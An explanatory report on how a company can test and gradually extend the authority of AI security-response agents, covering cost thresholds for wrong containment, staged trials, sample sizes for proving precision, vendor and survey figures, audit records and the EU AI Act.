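The cost of an interruption often depends more on when it happens than on how long it lasts, because re-enabling an account doesn't undo a missed deadline. Suppose Calder's agent wrongly suspends the payments clerk's account for an hour. At 10:00, this costs $500 in lost work. At 15:30, it makes her miss the 16:00 payment run, which costs $40,000 in late fees and delayed deliveries. If waiting for an analyst during a real attack would cost $5,000, the agent needs to be about 9% confident that the attack is real to suspend her account at 10:00, and 89% confident at 15:30.

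Calder could tighten the limit each afternoon, but it would do better to let her deputy take over the payment run. If that reduced the cost of a mistake at 15:30 to $1,000, the threshold would fall to 17%, and the agent could respond to a real attack much sooner. The deputy needs working access before 15:30, and the agent shouldn't be able to suspend both of them without approval.

In a hospital, the harm from wrong containment may not be meaningfully measurable in money. Automation might isolate a ward computer just as a nurse needs to check a patient's allergies, and reconnecting it ten minutes later doesn't help if the nurse has already given the drug. trackr.live suggests excluding devices such as tablets in surgical suites from automatic isolation. An analyst may still have to isolate an excluded device during a real attack, so the hospital would need another way to reach the records,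 such as a second computer on a separate network or a recent paper copy.

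## Testing agents before giving them more authority

Calder can limit the harm from a wrong containment, but it also needs to know how often its agent would make one. It can find out through a staged trial, which it should run separately for each action because an agent that is good at spotting infected laptops may be poor at spotting stolen accounts.

| Stage | What the agent does | What Calder measures |
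|---|---|---|
| Replay | Judges past incidents, with no connection to live systems | Precision of its proposed actions, and attacks it misses |
| Shadow | Investigates live alerts, but analysts don't see its answers | The same, plus when it would have acted and when the team did |
| Approval | Proposes actions to analysts | Analysts' reversals and their reasons, and the time from alert to containment |
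| Limited automation | Isolates laptops in a group of 50 without asking | Wrong isolations, the cost of each, missed attacks and time to containment |

In the replay, the agent should see only what analysts could have seen at the time. If a ticket contains the analyst's conclusion, or somebody has since corrected the asset list, the agent will do better than it would have live. Calder should include harmless events that looked like attacks, such as the gateway move that made 60 salespeople appear to be abroad. A replay can't show how an intruder would have reacted to the agent's actions.

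In the shadow stage, hiding the agent's answers from the analysts keeps their verdicts independent. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes a similarly cautious start in the university SOC, where two researchers working as analysts used the assistant on their own tickets before anyone else did. The assistant's tools were read-only, so a failed run wasted an investigation but changed nothing.

In the approval stage, Calder should collect the reasons for reversals afterwards, so that rejecting a request takes no more effort than approving it. A reversal doesn't always mean the agent was wrong. In the university SOC, analysts kept the assistant's verdict on 72 of 108 tickets. On seven tickets, the assistant's verdict was "malicious" and the analyst's was "benign", but the researchers found only one clear error, in which the assistant treated malware mentioned in an alert's reference notes as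 if it were on the computer. The other six were judgement calls. In two other cases, analysts dropped a recommended action because it had already been done.

For limited automation, Calder should pick the 50 laptops at random from ordinary staff laptops, so that the rest are a fair comparison. Only this stage shows the actual effects of a mistake, including lost work, missed deadlines and the time spent on release.

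Sophos field security chief Aaron Bugal told PCQuest that the first 90 to 180 days are especially important for reviewing autonomous decisions. That period is a reasonable minimum for routine alerts, but a company that is rarely attacked might face only two serious attacks in 180 days, so Calder should count incidents as well as days.

Some actions can skip stages. Overnight laptop isolation, for example, could go straight from replay to limited automation because it easily passes the cost test. Calder should still run the replay, because some agents are wrong far more often than they are right.

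### What 98% agreement leaves out

When CrowdStrike launched Charlotte AI Detection Triage, it reported more than 98% agreement with the triage decisions of human experts at Falcon Complete, its managed response service. The company presented this as evidence of accuracy, but the announcement doesn't include the number of detections or the number of attacks the agent missed.

Suppose 1,000 detections include 30 real attacks, and the experts judge all of them correctly. An agent with 98% agreement disagrees with the experts on 20 detections, but its usefulness depends on which 20:

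| The 20 disagreements | Attacks caught | Precision of "attack" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 harmless events called attacks | 30 of 30 | 60% |
| 10 of each kind | 20 of 30 | 67% |
| 20 attacks called harmless | 10 of 30 | 100% |

Software that called every detection harmless would score 97%.

There's no evidence that Charlotte AI misses two-thirds of attacks, but the 98% figure doesn't rule it out. A buyer should ask how many real attacks were in the sample and how many of them the agent dismissed.

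The experts can be wrong too. CrowdStrike developed Charlotte AI with the Falcon Complete team and trained it on millions of real triage decisions. If the experts tend to dismiss a certain kind of attack, the agent may have learned to do the same. A test that compares the agent's decisions with theirs would then count their shared mistakes as agreement.

Agreement on triage also doesn't show that the agent would choose the right response. The agent could agree with an expert that an intruder had taken over the payments clerk's account and still wrongly isolate the payroll server. *PocketAgents* (2026), which describes a library of defence agents, also distinguishes recognising suspicious behaviour from deciding when it is safe to act on it.

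### Tests of verdicts and tests of actions

Few researchers have tested these systems under working conditions. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* found that only 9 of 87 core studies used real SOC alert data or an operational deployment.

Most tests also end once the agent has judged an alert, before it takes any response action. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on alerts from public datasets. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) made agents search four days of recorded logs for evidence about each alert. Bono measured how Microsoft's phishing agent affected analysts' work, and Dropzone AI reports a 2025 Cloud Security Alliance study of Dropzone's investigation agent. Two papers tested response actions. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) used a simulator, and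 *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) used two live test networks.

| Evaluation | What it tested | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* | Verdicts | 100 alerts, half of them attacks | GPT-5 got 98 right; both mistakes were missed attacks |
| Tsegai and colleagues | Verdicts | 1,247 alerts, 225 of them attack-related | Five common designs missed 40% to 70% of attack alerts; the researchers' own missed 3.1% |
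| Bono | Analysts' verdicts | User-reported emails, in a randomised trial | With the agent, up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per analyst minute |
| Dropzone AI | Analysts' investigations | 148 participants, two alert scenarios | With the agent, 22–29% more accurate and 45–61% faster |
| Barnes | Actions | Four models, 40 simulated incidents each | At least one wrong containment in 45% to 82.5% of incidents |
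| Boboila and colleagues | Actions | Seven types of attack | Protected the final target in all six attacks that had one; fixed rules alone did so in four |

The Microsoft and Dropzone results are less independent than the others, because each company was reporting on its own product.

Tsegai and colleagues found that agents often treated an empty search as proof that an alert was harmless. One common design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Asking an agent to review its own answer also made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones.

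The researchers' own design uses a separate agent to challenge each verdict and requires stronger evidence to close an alert. Its 3.1% miss rate is promising, but the researchers designed it after studying failures on the same 1,247 alerts. The test was also easier than it looks, because two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms.

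In Barnes's simulator, models could isolate computers, block domains and reset user accounts while an attack progressed. GPT-5.2 acted in all 40 incidents and took at least one wrong containment action in 33. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted in 25 of the 40 and took at least one wrong action in 18. Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, so a test that checked only their identification of threats would have missed the wrong actions. The simulator covers only one kind of attack, and newer models may do better.

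The data an agent receives can matter more than the model. Boboila and colleagues gave a small model raw logs and let it propose actions but not carry them out. Only 18 of its 469 proposals were correct, and 313 would have isolated the defenders' own machine. When other software first condensed the logs into a short list of suspicious activity, the same model proposed four actions, all correct.

Precision on raw logs was 3.8%, above the 2.4% threshold in the earlier laptop calculation, but that calculation assumed that mistakes would affect ordinary laptops. A replay would have revealed the problem before the agent disconnected anything.

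### How many correct actions are enough

Four correct actions out of four is weak evidence that an agent is reliable, because an agent that is right half the time would, on average, pass one in 16 such four-action tests. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports an agent with perfect precision and recall on six alerts. The agent's advantage over fixed rules came from a single attack.

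If an agent's true precision is *p*, the chance that *n* independent actions are all correct is *pⁿ*. To be 95% confident that precision is at least 99%, a team needs enough correct actions that an agent with 99% precision would have at most a 5% chance of getting them all right:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest whole number that works is 299. Lower standards need far fewer:

| Precision to demonstrate | Correct actions needed, with no mistakes |
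|---|---|
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

If the agent proposed two laptop isolations a week, it would take almost three years to reach 299. But Calder's daytime limit for laptops requires only 80% confidence, so 14 correct isolations would be enough, and those would take seven weeks. Calder can therefore use the cost rule to decide how much evidence to collect for each action, as well as when the agent should act.

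A good agent can fail this test by bad luck. With a true precision of 99.5%, it would have a 22% chance of getting 299 actions in a row right. Calder can allow one mistake if it decides in advance to collect 473 actions instead. Calder shouldn't restart the count after each mistake, because even a worse agent would eventually pass.

The calculation also assumes that the actions are independent. Suppose 300 correct isolations come from 30 attacks, with ten laptops in each. A common correction divides the number of actions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 300 actions provide as much evidence as about 55 independent ones, which is enough to support a claim of roughly 95% precision but not 99%.

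Missed attacks are harder to measure because real attacks are rare. Calder might see only three in several months, and an agent that catches only 40% of attacks still has a 6% chance of catching all three.

Calder also has to look for missed attacks among the alerts the agent closed. In the earlier example, the worst agent missed 20 of 30 attacks and closed 990 alerts. If analysts checked a random 100 of those alerts, they would have about a 12% chance of finding none of the 20. Simulated attacks can supply more cases, although they will mostly resemble attacks the testers have already thought of.

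### Extending and withdrawing authority

Calder should write its rules for changing authority before the trial, while nobody has a result to defend. To extend the agent's authority, it could require all of the following:

- The agent has enough correct actions to meet the standard for that particular action, with related alerts counted as one incident.
- Analysts have checked a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the agent's verdicts, and the agent has caught an agreed share of simulated attacks.
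- The team has successfully released a test device or account.
- The change affects only one thing, such as the action, the group of assets or the hours.
- The accountable person has approved the change and set an expiry date.

Analysts' approval rate shouldn't be on this list, because it may show only that they have stopped checking.

Withdrawing authority should be easier than extending it. Any analyst on duty should be able to return an action to manual approval, but only the accountable person should be able to restore automation. If the agent contains an asset that the policy protects, Calder should stop automatic containment immediately, because the policy service should have blocked the action.

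Calder should judge ordinary mistakes by their rate as well as their number. Two wrong isolations in a quarter are alarming out of ten, but not out of 200. Calder could review the limit after two mistakes and require approval again after four in 20 actions. If mistakes are independent, an agent with 95% precision would make at least four in about 2% of 20-action sets, and one with 60% precision in about 98%. Requiring approval again weakens protection at night, so Calder should also plan who would cover those hours.

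A model update can invalidate earlier test results. Barnes gave all four models the same tools, yet the share of incidents with a wrong containment ranged from 45% to 82.5%. Changing the instructions or workflow can matter just as much. Tsegai and colleagues compared designs that all used the same model, and miss rates ranged from 3.1% to about 70%. Calder should therefore retest the agent after any change to its model, prompt, tools or data sources.

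Calder can test a new version without repeating the entire trial. It could run the old and new versions on the same 500 past alerts and have analysts judge only the cases where the answers differ. Until the new version passes, Calder can keep the old one or require approval for the agent's actions. If the vendor hosts the model, the contract should require advance notice of updates. Running the agent weekly on a fixed set of alerts could also reveal unannounced changes.

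### Keeping analysts in practice

In a Swimlane report, 24% of SOC analysts felt that AI had limited their ability to build skills, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*. In a separate survey cited in the article, 42% of security leaders were retraining entry-level analysts to supervise agents. But analysts who have rarely investigated alerts themselves will struggle to spot mistakes in an agent's investigation.

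Checking closed alerts without seeing the agent's verdicts would give analysts practice and reveal missed attacks. At 10 to 20 minutes each, 100 alerts a month would take 17 to 33 hours. Calder could give some of the alerts to junior analysts and have a senior colleague discuss the results with them.

Analysts could also work one shift a month without the agent's investigations, while automatic containment continued. They should practise isolating a laptop and disabling an account by hand, since they will have to do both if the policy service fails.

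### What security teams allow

Surveys give different figures for how many SOCs use agents. Strike48, which sells SOC agents, polled 534 security and IT leaders in the UK, Canada and the US for a November 2026 report, and 74% said they had deployed such agents. A month earlier, Infosecurity Magazine's *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* reported 25% active use in cyber defence, based on research by Flashpoint, a threat intelligence company.

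Other vendors' figures are in between. *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (IT-Online, 2026) reports that 40% of the 250 IT and security professionals in a Prophet Security survey used AI in daily SOC work, and another 56% were evaluating or piloting it. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports that 39% of respondents to a Dropzone survey used AI in full production. The surveys measured different things, so they can't establish how common response agents are.

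Strike48's 74% is also a poor measure of growth. Infosecurity Magazine compares it with 36% in May, but the earlier figure comes from Strike48's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), which covered only 100 leaders and counted those with agents in production for a single use case.

Many teams that deploy agents give them little authority. In Strike48's November survey, 47% said they had people carry out actions or approve them first, 23% let agents act within defined boundaries, and 30% allowed high or full autonomy. Arctic Wolf (2026), another security vendor, surveyed 1,350 decision-makers and found that only 53% trusted AI with even narrow actions such as blocking a malicious address.

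These answers may understate how much already runs automatically, since a manager may not know that Defender's attack disruption is on.

In Strike48's November survey, 57% of respondents said they would trust an agent if it proved accurate in their own environment over time, making this the most common condition. A staged trial can provide this evidence. Gartner, a research firm, predicts that by 2028, 70% of large SOCs will pilot agents but only 15% will achieve measurable improvements without structured evaluation. According to Help Net Security's *Gartner* (2026), buyers should ask for results from similar organisations and find out whether those results came from a short trial or sustained use.

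### Who answers for a wrong action

In TechRadar's *Trust and judgement*, an executive at Splunk, which sells security software, argues that responsibility for a security incident stays with named leaders even when an AI system acts alone. That is a good principle inside a company, but several organisations may have contributed to one mistake. The record of each action needs to separate their decisions:

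| Party | What the record should show |
|---|---|
| Customer | Who set the limit and when, the asset's label and exclusions, who approved the action and what the request showed them |
| Vendor | The versions of the model, prompt and software, the evidence and confidence score, and any change since the last test |
| Managed service | Which analyst acted, under which role, what the customer had instructed, and when the service told the customer |

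Calder was responsible for the outdated label on its warehouse laptop. The vendor might share responsibility if it had changed the model the night before without notice. The managed service might also share it if an outside analyst had approved the isolation despite an instruction to call the warehouse first. The record can establish these facts, but the contracts and the law determine who pays.

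Many companies would struggle to produce such a record. Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions* (2026) describes a Palo Alto Networks report on cloud development, in which 40% of organisations had been unable to reconstruct an agent's actions. The report also found that 53% of engineers logged agents' actions under their own identities or access tokens. Security teams may keep better records than developers, but they would have the same problem if an agent used an analyst's account, so each agent needs its own identity.

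The EU's AI Act probably doesn't require human oversight of an ordinary response agent. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires effective human oversight only for high-risk systems. These include safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under recital 55, however, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components. A power company's response agent could therefore fall outside Article 14 even if it can isolate a control-room computer.

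A recital guides how courts interpret a law but isn't binding. The word "solely" matters because the same product could be high-risk if it also controlled water pressure or evaluated employees' performance. Companies should also check for later amendments and for other laws that apply to their industry. Calder distributes food, which isn't on the Act's list of critical infrastructure, so its approval points are probably voluntary under this law.
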